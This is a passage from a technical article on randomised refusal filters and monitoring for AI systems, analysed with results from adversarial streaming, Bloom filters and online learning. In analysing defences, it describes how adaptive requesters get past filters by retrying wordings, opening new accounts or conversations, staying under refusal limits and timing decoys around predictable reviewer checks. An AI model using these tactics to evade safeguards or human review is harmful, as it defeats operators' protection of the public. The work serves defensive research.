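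Javeri and colleagues instead propose a deterministic defence that distorts the scores so that they lead the attacker in the wrong direction. It reduced the 99.4% to 30.7% without changing any label. Deterministic distortion also has weaknesses, however. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) studied an earlier defence of this type that reverses the movement of the scores over some ranges. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% when the attacker began alternating between lowering and raising the visible score. Fu and colleagues suggest a more irregular distortion. Both 2026 papers compare noise with a defence they introduce, and Javeri and colleagues used noise half as strong as in Qin and colleagues' main comparison.

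These results apply only partly to refusals, because a requester usually sees a verdict but no score. As Fu and colleagues point out, a defence that changes scores but never labels has no effect on an attacker who sees only labels. So noise can hide a filter's boundary only if it sometimes changes the verdict, which means letting through some forbidden messages near the boundary and refusing some permitted ones.

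### Answering only some of the time

An operator can withhold replies at random instead of adding noise to the filter. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) analyse such a mechanism for language models in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They measure its protection by how much the requester learns about a forbidden question, so even a reply that looks harmless can count as a leak.

Let $A$ be the set of forbidden answers to that question, $p(a)$ the requester's initial belief in answer $a$, and $p(a \mid h)$ the belief after seeing the replies $h$. The leakage is

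$$\sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid h)\, \log \frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(a)},$$

averaged over the replies that the system might give. With natural logarithms, a requester whose belief in a single forbidden answer rises from 10% to 90% has gained $0.9 \ln 9$, or about 2 units.

The mechanism borrows from randomised response, a technique that lets people in a survey answer sensitive questions partly by chance. For each request, the system returns the model's reply with probability $t$ and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty one. If a single reply can leak at most $L$ units and the operator wants an average of at most $\varepsilon$, the right probability is

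$$t = \min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\, 1\right).$$

An empty reply leaks nothing because the coin toss is independent of the model's answer, so these refusals pass the simulatability test. The other replies leak at most $L$, so the average leakage is at most $tL$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. If the operator used the mechanism only on requests that a secret filter flagged as suspicious, an empty reply would reveal something about the filter.

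Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound for a list of $k$ requests when the mechanism treats each one separately, as it would if the requester opened a new conversation every time. The total leakage is at most

$$k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j,$$

where $D_j$ measures how far reply $j$ depends on the earlier replies beyond what the forbidden answer itself explains. The extra terms are zero if, once the forbidden answer is fixed, the model's replies are either fully determined or independent of one another. They matter when replies are informative only in combination. A coded message and its key may each reveal nothing alone, but together they reveal everything. The result doesn't cover a requester who chooses each request after seeing the previous reply.

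If an empty reply is worthless to an ordinary user, permitted requests lose usefulness in the same proportion, with the expected usefulness of each falling to exactly $t$ times its original value. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that, under any mechanism that keeps leakage below $\varepsilon$, a person with a permitted question can learn at most $\varepsilon$ plus whatever information is unrelated to the forbidden question or points away from its forbidden answers. If a chemist's legitimate question has the same answer as a forbidden one, no mechanism can give the chemist much more than it gives an attacker.

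Suppose one reply leaks at most 2 units and the operator wants an average of at most 0.1. Then $t$ is 5%, and ordinary users lose 95% of their replies. The table shows the results over 20 requests when the extra terms are zero.

| Share of requests answered | Leakage bound for one request | Leakage bound for 20 requests | Chance of at least one reply to 20 identical requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 2 | 64% |
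| 1% | 0.02 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 0.25% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 5% |

If the system answers 5% of requests, the bound for 20 requests is as high as for one unprotected reply. If the requests are identical and the model always gives the same reply, the actual average is lower, about 1.3 units (64% of 2), because a second copy of the reply adds nothing. To keep the total for 20 requests down to 0.1, the system can answer only one request in 400. It could instead reuse the same coin toss each time a question is repeated, but it would then have to recognise reworded versions of the question.

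The operator also needs a value for $L$, the most that any reply to any request could reveal to any requester under consideration. $L$ depends on what the requester believes beforehand. If the requester initially gives the forbidden answer a chance of one in a million, a reply that raises this to 90% leaks about 12 units instead of 2, and $t$ falls from 5% to 0.8%. Nobody can check every possible request to a large language model, so in practice $L$ would be an estimate, and the guarantee would depend on its accuracy.

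### Average leakage and a full breach

Even a correct bound limits only the average leak, and very different outcomes can have the same average. A system that leaked 0.1 units every time would raise the requester's belief in the forbidden answer from 10% to about 18%. The randomised mechanism with $t$ at 5% also leaks 0.1 units on average, but it leaks nothing 19 times in 20, and once in 20 times it raises the belief to 90%, which reveals practically the whole answer.

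The two may be equally acceptable for harms that build up gradually, but not under any-breach loss, because the randomised mechanism has a one-in-twenty chance of failing completely on the first request. If 1,000 people each send one forbidden request that the model would answer, about 50 will get a reply. To keep the chance of any of them getting a reply below 1%, the operator would have to set $t$ at about 1 in 100,000, and ordinary users would then also get a reply only once in 100,000 requests.

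## Keeping a random choice secret

A requester can get past fresh draws by repeating one request until it is accepted, and past a single hidden draw by trying one attack type after another until one works. Intermediate policies include making the draw depend on the text of the request, renewing it on a schedule, and closing an account after a few refusals.

### Keyed decisions

For a keyed decision, the operator holds a secret key $K$, such as a string of 128 random bits, and feeds it into a pseudorandom function $F_K$ together with the request $x$. The same request always produces the same output. Without the key, no feasible amount of computation can tell the outputs from independent random draws. In the ten-filter example, the operator could run filter number

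$$1 + (F_K(x) \bmod 10).$$

This has the same effect as a secret table that assigns a filter to every wording, but the operator stores only the key.

A requester with a type 4 attack has a one-in-ten chance of success with each new wording, so they need ten wordings on average. Once a wording works, it keeps working for that requester and anyone they share it with. Over 1,000 forbidden requests, the requester gets about nine refusals and 991 breaches, only slightly fewer breaches than the 995.5 with one hidden roll. *Adaptively Robust Resettable Streaming* (2026) points to the same weakness in sampling methods that attach a permanent random number to each item, which leaves them open to adaptive attacks.

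The operator can also include the date in the function's input, so that a wording that succeeds one day may be refused the next, but a refused wording may then succeed on a later day. Adding the account name means that a wording that succeeds on one account may fail on others, but an attacker can then retry a refused wording from a new account.

The system can also convert each request to a standard form before applying the key, so that equivalent requests share a draw. This is easy when requests differ only in spacing and capital letters, but hard when they are paraphrases. If the requester can find $v$ wordings that the system treats as different, the chance of at least one breach is $1 - 0.9^v$, or 88% for twenty wordings.

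Merging too many versions of a question can help the requester. Suppose the system recognises every version of a forbidden question, whatever the attack type, and always uses the same filter for it. The requester can then try all ten attack types, and one is certain to get through. If the system drew a filter separately for each version, the chance of at least one getting through would be only 65%.

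The operator can avoid this by reusing the verdict instead of the filter. Once the system has refused a question, it refuses every later version of it, and the requester never has more than the original one-in-ten chance. But a false refusal becomes permanent too.

### What a key can guarantee

Computer scientists have worked out what a secret key can and cannot do for Bloom filters, which are compact records of a list. A Bloom filter accepts every item on the list, but it wrongly accepts a small share $\varepsilon$ of other items. Allowing these errors reduces the memory needed to about $n \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits for a list of $n$ items. A list of a million email addresses with a 1% error rate takes less than a megabyte.

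*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) gives the example of a mail service that stores its approved senders in a Bloom filter. A spammer can send messages from new accounts to their own inbox and see which ones arrive. The 1% figure applies only when the address doesn't depend on the filter's random choices, which is no longer true once the spammer picks addresses based on earlier results.

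They define security through a game. The attacker chooses the list, makes $t$ queries one at a time, and then names a new item that the filter should wrongly accept. The filter is resilient if this succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the queries have gained the attacker nothing. There are three main results:

- If pseudorandom permutations exist (scrambling functions that look random to anyone without the key), any Bloom filter can be made resilient against every attacker with realistic computing power. The new filter scrambles each item with a secret key before looking it up. It needs only enough extra memory for the key, and its error rate rises by a negligible amount.
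- If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient attacker can find a false acceptance with probability as close to 1 as desired. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. For a filter with $m$ bits of memory, the attack needs on the order of $m/\varepsilon_0^2$ queries, where $\varepsilon_0 = 2^{-m/n}$ is the lowest error rate possible with that much memory. The result requires $\varepsilon_0$ not to be vanishingly small and the set of possible items to be much larger than $m/\varepsilon_0^2$.
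- Against an attacker with unlimited computing power but only $t$ queries, a resilient filter exists that needs no one-way functions. Its memory is on the order of $n\log(1/\varepsilon) + t$ bits.

In the second result's attack, the attacker builds a copy of the filter by querying random items and then searching for a list and a set of random choices that would have produced the same answers. This search is feasible if one-way functions don't exist. The copy behaves much like the real filter, and the attacker can look for errors in it without sending further queries.

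The result also covers filters that change their behaviour at random. Naor and Yogev consider one that sometimes accepts an item at random, and another that switches to a second, independent filter after a random number of queries. Both are harder to imitate, but an attacker who could reverse every function would still succeed. Random acceptance and switching therefore can't replace a cryptographic key when the number of queries has no fixed limit.

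For refusals, the guarantee covers the choice of filter but not the filters' own weaknesses. A Bloom filter can scramble an item completely because it only checks whether two scrambled items match, but a safety filter has to read the message, so an attacker can still learn what kinds of text it misses. Resilience also doesn't lower the original error rate, so a requester who knows nothing about the key still succeeds with one new wording in ten.

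*Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2025) extends this kind of security to Bloom filters that include a trained model, which brings the theory a little closer to safety filters.

The game also requires the attacker to name an item every time, while a real requester can wait for a good opportunity. Suppose the queries reveal whether a bet will succeed, and it will one time in ten. An attacker who must bet every time wins 10% of bets, no better than chance against a filter with a 10% error rate, but one who is allowed to pass can bet only on sure successes and win every bet.

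*Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (Lotan and Naor, 2025) compares definitions of security that deal with this problem. The strictest is a test that lets the attacker bet or pass. A correct bet earns $1/\varepsilon$ and a wrong one loses $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, so blind guessing breaks even, and a filter is secure if no attacker can expect a noticeable profit. The paper proves that a filter can fail this test even if no adaptive attacker can make its whole record of errors look worse than independent coin tosses would. The keyed construction of Naor and Yogev passes the test.

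### Redrawing on a schedule

The operator can keep one hidden filter for $m$ requests and then draw again, instead of tying the draw to the text. Suppose a requester sees every verdict, knows when the redraws happen, and sends only forbidden requests. For $m$ up to 10, the requester's best strategy is to try a new attack type each time until one gets through, then repeat it until the next redraw.

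The $i$-th request after a redraw succeeds if the gap is among the first $i$ types on the requester's list, which has probability $i/10$. No strategy can do better, because if the gap is not among the first $i$ types that the requester would try after successive refusals, all $i$ requests fail. The average share of requests that get through is therefore

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i}{10} = \frac{m+1}{20}.$$

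This share is 10% for $m=1$, 30% for $m=5$ and 55% for $m=10$. For longer periods, the requester loses an average of 4.5 requests searching after each redraw, so the share is $1 - 4.5/m$.

A requester who can use only one attack type gets an average of 10% of their requests through, whatever the value of $m$, but the breaches come in runs of $m$. The table compares the two requesters and gives each one's chance of at least one breach in ten requests.

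| Filter redrawn every | One type: share through | One type: at least one breach | All types: share through | All types: at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request | 10% | 65% | 10% | 65% |
| 2 requests | 10% | 41% | 15% | 67% |
| 5 requests | 10% | 19% | 30% | 75% |
| 10 requests | 10% | 10% | 55% | 100% |

Keeping the same draw for longer helps only against a requester who is stuck with one type, and only under any-breach loss. If the requester can switch types, a new draw for every request is best on both measures. Hiding the redraw schedule makes the attack less efficient, but the requester can still notice a redraw when a type that used to work starts to fail.

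The requester must also have no control over when redraws happen. Aspnes (2020) gives the example of a treap in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*. A treap is a data structure that stores items in a branching tree so that a search can skip most of them. Each new item gets a random priority, and items with higher priority sit nearer the top. If the user's operations don't depend on the priorities, the tree stays reasonably balanced. In a treap of 1,000 items, each item is then on average at most about 12 steps from the top.

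An adaptive user can ruin this by inserting the items in order and watching where each one lands. Whenever an item's priority is not lower than all the earlier ones, the user deletes and reinserts it to get a new draw. This produces one long chain, in which a search may have to pass through every item. Later items take many more attempts, since each success lowers the priority that the next item must fall below.

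A chatbot that picks a filter at the start of each conversation has a similar problem. The requester can open new conversations until a type 4 attack gets through, which takes ten on average, and then send all further type 4 requests there. Redrawing the filter at fixed times would prevent this.

### How long a hidden draw can last

The hidden roll in the ten-filter example has only ten possible values, so nine refusals are always enough to identify it. A larger secret can stay hidden much longer if each answer reveals only a little of it. Theorists have studied this for streaming algorithms, which process a long series of items while storing only a small summary called a sketch.

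A classic sketch estimates the sum of the squared counts of all items, which is large when a few items occur very often. It secretly assigns each item a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds that sign to a running total each time the item arrives. The square of the total equals this sum on average. Practical versions average the squares of many such totals.

Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe how an adaptive user can defeat the sketch. If the sketch keeps a single total, the user adds an item and looks at the new estimate. If the estimate rises, the item has the same sign as those already there, and the user keeps it. If it falls, the user removes the item. After about 200 tries, some 100 items remain, all with the same sign. The true answer is 100, but the sketch's estimate is $100^2$, or 10,000.

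One defence is to keep several hidden copies. In *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020) run several sketches with independent random choices but publish the estimate of only one at a time. They leave the published estimate unchanged until that sketch's current estimate has moved by a set proportion. They then publish a new estimate and switch to another sketch. An adversary learns almost nothing about a sketch while it is in use, and what they learn at the switch doesn't help them against the next one.

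This method needs one copy for each change in the published figure, so it works well only when the figure can't change often. If items can only be added, a count that grows from one to a million doubles about 20 times, so about 20 copies are enough for an estimate within a factor of two. If the adversary can also remove items, they can make the count rise and fall until the copies run out.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that a refined version estimates the number of distinct items in a stream without removals to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ at every step, with high probability. It needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times as much memory as the best ordinary sketch. A version with a secret key needs essentially no extra memory against an adversary with limited computing power.

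A second defence uses differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics so that no individual's data affects the result much. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) uses the noise to protect the algorithm's random choices instead of people's data. The algorithm runs many copies and publishes a noisy combination of their estimates, so no answer depends much on any one copy and it can reuse the copies many times. According to Woodruff and Zhou, this reduces memory use quadratically. Where the first method would need 10,000 copies, the second needs on the order of 100, apart from smaller factors.

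The same saving is possible in data analysis, where the hidden draw is a random sample from a population. An analyst asks $k$ questions about averages in the population, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and wants every answer to be within $\alpha$ of the truth. Using a new sample for each question takes about $k/\alpha^2$ data points. Earlier methods based on differential privacy reduced this to about $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, proved that about

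$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

are enough, which matches the known lower limit apart from logarithmic factors. For a million questions and an error of 0.01, and leaving out those factors, the three figures are 10 billion, 10 million and 110,000.

However, no hidden draw can last indefinitely. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, consider a system that estimates the length of a vector (a list of $n$ numbers) from $k$ weighted sums with secret weights. If all the questions are fixed in advance, the number it can answer grows exponentially with $k$. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the system can answer about $k$ questions by using new weights each time, or about $k^2$ by reusing the weights and adding noise.

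They prove that no method with fixed weights can do better than $k^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Their attack applies whenever $n > 40k$ and the answers must be accurate to within a constant percentage. With probability at least 0.9, it produces a sequence of questions in which nearly half the answers are wrong. The system can't prevent this by computing more, knowing the attack in advance or changing how it answers after every question.

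A long-running system therefore has to replace its secret eventually. Gribelyuk and colleagues do this for the sum of squared counts when items can be both added and removed. Their algorithm uses each random sketch for a proven limit of at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$ adaptive queries before drawing a new one, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted relative error. It needs hardly more memory than one not designed to resist adversaries.

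Much simpler defences might be enough if the adversary had no memory. *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (2025) gives efficient algorithms that withstand adversaries who see only the latest output and remember little or nothing else. A person attacking a chatbot can keep notes, so an operator can't rely on the attacker having so little memory.

These methods help refusals less than they help estimates. Noise and rounding can leave an estimate slightly wrong but still useful, whereas a verdict is either right or wrong. The secret in the ten-filter example is also very small, because the operator has only ten filters. A key avoids this second problem by generating a separate choice for every wording, so one verdict reveals nothing about the next choice.

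### Random samples that the adversary can watch

An operator might send a random sample of requests to human reviewers to learn what the traffic looks like. If delays reveal which requests went to a reviewer, a requester can use that information to choose later requests that try to make the sample misleading.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe an attack on a sampler that keeps each number it receives with a fixed probability. The adversary first sends 0.5, the middle of the range from 0 to 1. If the sampler keeps a number, the adversary next sends the midpoint of the upper half of the current range, and otherwise the midpoint of the lower half. Each new number is therefore larger than all those kept so far and smaller than all those left out, so the final sample consists of the smallest numbers in the stream.

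This attack needs extremely precise numbers, since each step halves the range. A risk score with a million possible values allows only about 20 halvings. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a moderately larger sample is enough when the number of categories is limited. Let $R$ be the collection of categories whose shares the operator wants to estimate. A uniform random sample of size

$$k \ge \frac{2\,\big(\ln|R| + \ln(2/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

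estimates all the shares to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, even if the adversary sees the sample at every step. The length of the stream doesn't matter.

Suppose an operator wants to estimate the share of requests that score below each of a million possible thresholds, to within ten percentage points and with 99% confidence. A sample of about 3,800 requests is enough, even against an adaptive adversary. The sample size depends on $\ln|R|$, where $R$ is the collection of thresholds. Without an adaptive adversary, the VC dimension, a measure of complexity that equals 1 for thresholds, could replace $\ln|R|$, although the constant in front would also change. An adaptive adversary makes some increase in sample size unavoidable, because for some collections with a VC dimension of 1, samples smaller than about $\ln|R|/\ln n$ fail, where $n$ is the length of the stream.

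*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) shows that a sample of fixed size can work against every adaptive adversary only if the set of categories has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when one of the categories fits all the data. When it is finite, a sample whose size is proportional to it is enough for a given accuracy, however many categories there are.

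Sampling holds up this well because it tosses a new coin for every item. The damage can be limited even when the results of past tosses remain visible and affect later decisions. *Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch* (Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that groups points as they arrive and makes each one a new centre with a probability that rises with its distance from the nearest existing centre. The adversary sees all the centres and can choose later points in response. Compared with running the method again on the same points with new coins, this adaptivity can raise the expected cost by a factor of at most order $\log\Delta/\log\log\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between points, and some adversaries achieve this.

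### Stopping after a few refusals

The operator can also limit the number of refusals a requester can receive. Suppose the system makes a fresh draw for every request, each forbidden request gets through with probability $p$, and the operator closes the account at the $r$-th refusal. The chance of at least one breach is $1-(1-p)^r$, the same as for $r$ attempts with no limit. In the ten-filter example, this is 10% for $r=1$ and 27% for $r=3$. Successful requests don't count towards the limit, so a requester who gets through can continue. The average number of breaches before the account closes is $rp/(1-p)$, or one third for $r=3$ in the same example.

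A limit on refusals works less well when the policy makes one hidden random choice than when it makes a new one for each request. If the third refusal closes the account, a requester who tries different types of request has a 30% chance of finding one that gets through before then, only slightly higher than with new choices each time. But after that, every request of that type gets through, and the account never closes.

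Someone with several accounts can start again after each closure. With $A$ accounts and fresh draws, the chance of a breach is $1-(1-p)^{rA}$. With a limit of three refusals per account, using ten accounts instead of one raises this chance from 27% to 96%. The filters would have to miss no more than about one forbidden request in 3,000 to keep it below 1%. If all the accounts share one hidden roll, what the requester learns on one carries over to the next, and four accounts with three refusals each guarantee a breach.

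The limit can lock out honest users because some of their permitted requests are falsely refused. If each permitted request has an independent 1% chance of being refused, a limit of one refusal locks out $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of honest users within 100 requests, while a limit of three locks out 8%. False refusals accumulate, so after 1,000 requests even the limit of three has locked out more than 99%. At the 2% rate of the ten-filter example, a limit of one locks out 87% within 100 requests and a limit of three locks out 32%.

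The burden also falls unevenly on users. A toxicologist whose legitimate questions are refused 10% of the time would reach three refusals after an average of 30 requests, while someone who asks only for recipes might never reach three.

The operator can let old refusals expire, for instance by closing an account only after three refusals in the same month. At a 1% false-refusal rate, someone who sends 100 requests a month would have an 8% chance of losing the account each month. An attacker could stop after two refusals every month and never lose the account. That allows 24 failed attempts a year, and if each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one breach within the year is about 92%.

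## Filters that learn from partial feedback

A filter that stays in service for months can learn from its errors. Suppose the operator starts with a set of candidate rules for telling forbidden requests from permitted ones, doesn't know which rule is right, and updates the policy after discovering an error. Total-error loss is the natural measure, because a policy that learns from errors has to make some. Randomising helps such a policy a little if the operator hears about every error, and sometimes a great deal if half of the errors stay hidden.

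### When one rule is perfect

In the simplest case, one of the rules classifies every request correctly, and after each decision the operator learns whether the request was forbidden. The operator can then discard every rule that got the request wrong. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes a policy that always follows the majority of the surviving rules. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with $N$ rules the policy makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, which is three for ten rules and 19 for a million.

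The lowest possible mistake bound depends on how the rules disagree as well as on how many there are. Shalev-Shwartz (2008), in *Agnostic Online learnability*, illustrates this with four rules and three requests:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | answer | answer | refuse | refuse |
| Request B | answer | refuse | either | either |
| Request C | either | either | answer | refuse |

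An adversary sends A first and declares the policy's decision wrong. If A is permitted, rules 1 and 2 remain possible and the adversary sends B. If A is forbidden, rules 3 and 4 remain possible and the adversary sends C. The policy gets the second request wrong too, and one rule still fits both outcomes.

This plan is a tree of depth 2, with a request at each fork and, for each path, a rule that fits it. The Littlestone dimension $L$ of a set of rules is the depth of the deepest such complete tree. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that $L$ is the best mistake bound a deterministic policy can have. The policy that achieves it splits the surviving rules into those that would answer the current request and those that would refuse it, then follows the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If both groups had dimension $L$, placing the current request above their two trees would make a tree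 of depth $L+1$, which is impossible. So each mistake lowers the dimension of the surviving rules.

An infinite set of rules can have a small dimension. If exactly one message is forbidden and the operator doesn't know which, the set contains one rule for every possible message, but $L$ is 1. The policy answers everything until the first breach, which identifies the forbidden message. By contrast, $L$ is infinite for a threshold on a continuous risk score. The adversary can make the policy wrong every time by sending messages that score in the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie.

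Randomising helps little in this setting. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz point out in *Agnostic Online Learning* that an adversary can follow a random path down the deepest tree. Every policy then errs on half of the requests on average, so even a randomised policy can't average fewer than $L/2$ mistakes.

### When no rule is perfect

If every rule makes some errors, an adversary can make a deterministic policy wrong every time. The argument goes back to the information theorist Thomas Cover in 1965 and needs only two rules, "always answer" and "always refuse". The adversary predicts each of the policy's decisions and chooses a request that makes it wrong, so the policy makes $T$ mistakes in $T$ requests. Exactly one of the two rules is wrong on each request, so their errors add up to $T$ and the better one makes at most $T/2$. Any deterministic policy can therefore be forced to have regret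 of at least $T/2$.

An adversary facing a real filter would need requests that look the same to the filter but differ in whether they are harmful. For example, a toxicologist and a poisoner might ask about a lethal dose in identical words. An adversary who can predict the filter's decisions would have the poisoner ask when it is about to answer and the toxicologist ask when it is about to refuse.

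Randomised weighted majority avoids this problem. In the version that Shalev-Shwartz analyses, a rule that has made $m$ mistakes has weight $e^{-\eta m}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The policy refuses with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by rules that output "refuse". The adversary must fix the request's true status before the policy's random draw, so when the weight is evenly split between refusing and answering, the chance of an error is one half whichever status it chooses. If the adversary chooses one status more often, the weight shifts towards the rule that predicts it.

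The proof follows the total weight, which starts at $N$ for $N$ rules. A request on which the policy errs with probability $p$ lowers the logarithm of the total by at least $\eta p - \eta^2/8$. The total can't fall below the weight of the best rule, which is $e^{-\eta k}$ if that rule makes $k$ mistakes. Combining the two facts gives

$$\text{expected mistakes} \;\le\; k + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8},$$

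and the best choice of $\eta$ turns this into $k + \sqrt{\tfrac12 T \ln N}$. In Cover's game with a million requests, a deterministic policy makes a million mistakes and this one averages at most 500,589.

Randomising still gains only about a factor of two. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, show that this is typical when the operator sees every outcome. For a given set of rules and a large $k$, the best deterministic policy makes about $2k$ mistakes and the best randomised one about $k$. They add that a factor of two can make a useful policy useless, since doubling a 25% error rate gives 50%, the same as a coin toss.

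Littlestone and Warmuth prove their bound for an adversary whose requests depend on all the earlier decisions, provided that the policy makes a fresh random draw for each request. A policy that instead draws a single number between 0 and 1 at the start, and compares it with the refusal probability on every request, gives the same average only if the requests don't depend on earlier decisions. A requester who adapts to the decisions can compute the refusal probability from past outcomes, and each decision shows whether the hidden number is above or below that probability. After locating the number, the requester can predict most decisions and apply Cover's argument.

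But a hidden draw is safe if the policy replaces it as soon as it fails. Littlestone and Warmuth credit Maass with a policy for when one rule is perfect. It picks a rule at random, follows it until it errs, and then picks again from the rules that still fit all the outcomes. With $N$ rules, it makes at most $\ln N$ mistakes on average, or 2.3 for ten rules. Reacting to its verdicts doesn't help an adversary, because a correct verdict reveals only that the current rule is one of those that still fit, and each of these remains equally likely. The hidden draw in the ten-filter example let through 995.5 of 1,000 attacks because the operator never found out that the filter had failed.

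### Apple tasting

Operators rarely learn the true status of every request. In a problem called apple tasting, the learner finds out the truth after only one of the two possible decisions, like someone who can tell whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it and learns nothing about the apples they throw away. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter. Users can report spam they find in the inbox, but they rarely look in the spam folder, so the filter gets little feedback on legitimate mail it put there.

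AI filters can face this problem in either direction:

- The system answers a request, and someone later reports the harm. Refused requests produce no reports, so false refusals stay hidden.
- The system holds back the requests it flags, and a person reviews them. Nobody looks at the answered ones, so breaches stay hidden.

The theory assumes that feedback is immediate and always correct. Reviewers can come fairly close to this, but reports of harm may take months or never arrive, so the bounds are too optimistic for filters that learn from those reports.

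The direction of the feedback can determine how hard the problem is. Suppose again that exactly one unknown message is forbidden. If the operator learns from harm reports, the policy can answer everything until a report identifies the forbidden message, so it makes only one mistake. If the operator learns only from flagged requests, a policy that answers everything gets no feedback. A requester could then send 1,000 different messages 1,000 times each. Flagging each message once to check it causes about 1,000 false refusals, but if the policy leaves even one message unchecked, that message could be the forbidden one and lead to 1,000 breaches.

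*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a deterministic policy for this case. Over a million requests, it answers each message the first 1,000 times it appears and flags it the next time. The forbidden message causes at most 1,000 breaches before the policy flags it. At most 1,000 messages can appear often enough to cause a false refusal, so the policy makes at most about 2,000 mistakes in total. For any set of rules with $L = 1$, a version of this policy makes at most $1 + 2\sqrt{T}$ mistakes.

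They also describe a randomised method from Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, who introduced apple tasting. It starts from a deterministic policy designed for full feedback, which makes at most $M_+$ false refusals and $M_-$ breaches. Whenever that policy would answer, the method flags the request anyway with probability $\sqrt{M_-/T}$. These random checks cause at most $\sqrt{TM_-}$ false refusals on average. The underlying policy needs to learn from at most $M_-$ breaches, and an average of fewer than $\sqrt{T/M_-}$ forbidden requests get through before a check catches one. Altogether, the expected number of mistakes is at most

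$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

With one forbidden message, $M_+$ is 0 and $M_-$ is 1, so the bound is 2,000 for a million requests. A randomised filter has no real advantage in this example.

### The gap when one rule is perfect

It does for some other sets of rules. Raman and colleagues prove that, for any set that contains a perfect rule and has a finite Littlestone dimension $L$, a randomised policy can keep the expected number of mistakes over $T$ requests below $3\sqrt{LT}$. They conjectured, but did not prove, that a deterministic policy can also always learn from this kind of feedback.

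Chase and Mehalel proved the conjecture. Their deterministic policy makes at most on the order of $\sqrt{LT\log T}$ mistakes, and for some sets of rules no deterministic policy can improve on that order. Randomising therefore reduces mistakes on those sets by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log T}$. For a million requests, this factor is about 3.7, using natural logarithms and ignoring the constants in the two bounds.

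For each surviving rule, the deterministic policy counts how many answered requests the rule would have flagged. A rule with count $c$ has weight $2^{\eta c}$, and the policy flags a request when the rules that would flag it have a total weight of at least $N$. If the reviewer finds that the request was permitted, the policy discards all of those rules.

For the perfect rule, the count is the number of breaches so far. It can't go much above $(\log_2 N)/\eta$, because the perfect rule's weight would then be enough on its own to flag the next forbidden request. Chase and Mehalel also show that there are at most $6\eta T$ false refusals. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two bounds gives a total on the order of $\sqrt{T\log N}$. Over $T$ requests, a set of rules of dimension $L$, however large, can be replaced by at most $T^L$ rules, and putting $N = T^L$ into the formula gives the factor of $\log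 T$.

### An adversary that works in phases

The gap becomes much larger when even the best rule makes $k$ mistakes. For a broad group of rule sets that Chase and Mehalel call hard, the best deterministic policy makes about $\sqrt{kT}$ mistakes over $T$ requests, and the best randomised policy makes about $k + \sqrt{T}$. With a million requests and $k = 1{,}000$, that is about 31,600 mistakes for the deterministic policy and 2,000 for the randomised one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

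Their simplest proof uses an adversary that works in phases. With these numbers, it needs 32 rules and 31 phases of 31,600 requests each. In phase 1, only rule 1 flags the requests, in phase 2, only rule 2 does, and so on. Rule 32 never flags anything.

1. Whenever the policy flags a request, the adversary makes that request a permitted one. Every flag is therefore a false refusal.
2. If the policy flags at least 1,000 requests in every phase, it makes at least 31,000 false refusals. The adversary makes all the other requests permitted too, so rule 32 is perfect.
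3. If the policy flags fewer than 1,000 requests in some phase, the adversary makes all the answered requests in that phase forbidden. The policy then commits more than 30,600 breaches. The rule for that phase is wrong only about the flagged requests, so it has made fewer than 1,000 errors.

The adversary can plan all this in advance by simulating the deterministic policy. The policy gets no feedback on the breaches, because nobody reviews the requests it answers.

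In effect, $k$ limits how many decoys the adversary can send. Suppose the operator checks every hundredth request, which makes 316 checks in a phase. The adversary sends a harmless request as a decoy at each check and forbidden requests the rest of the time, so the checks find only harmless requests. If the operator checks at random moments instead, the adversary doesn't know where to put the decoys. Even 1,000 of them scattered over a phase would fool only about 3% of the checks.

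Raman and colleagues adapt randomised weighted majority to use such checks. Their policy flags every request with at least a small minimum probability, about 1 in 760 for 32 rules and a million requests. It learns only from flagged requests, and gives more influence to an outcome that it had little chance of seeing, which makes its estimate of each rule's errors correct on average. The expected number of mistakes is at most

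$$k + 3\sqrt{T\ln N},$$

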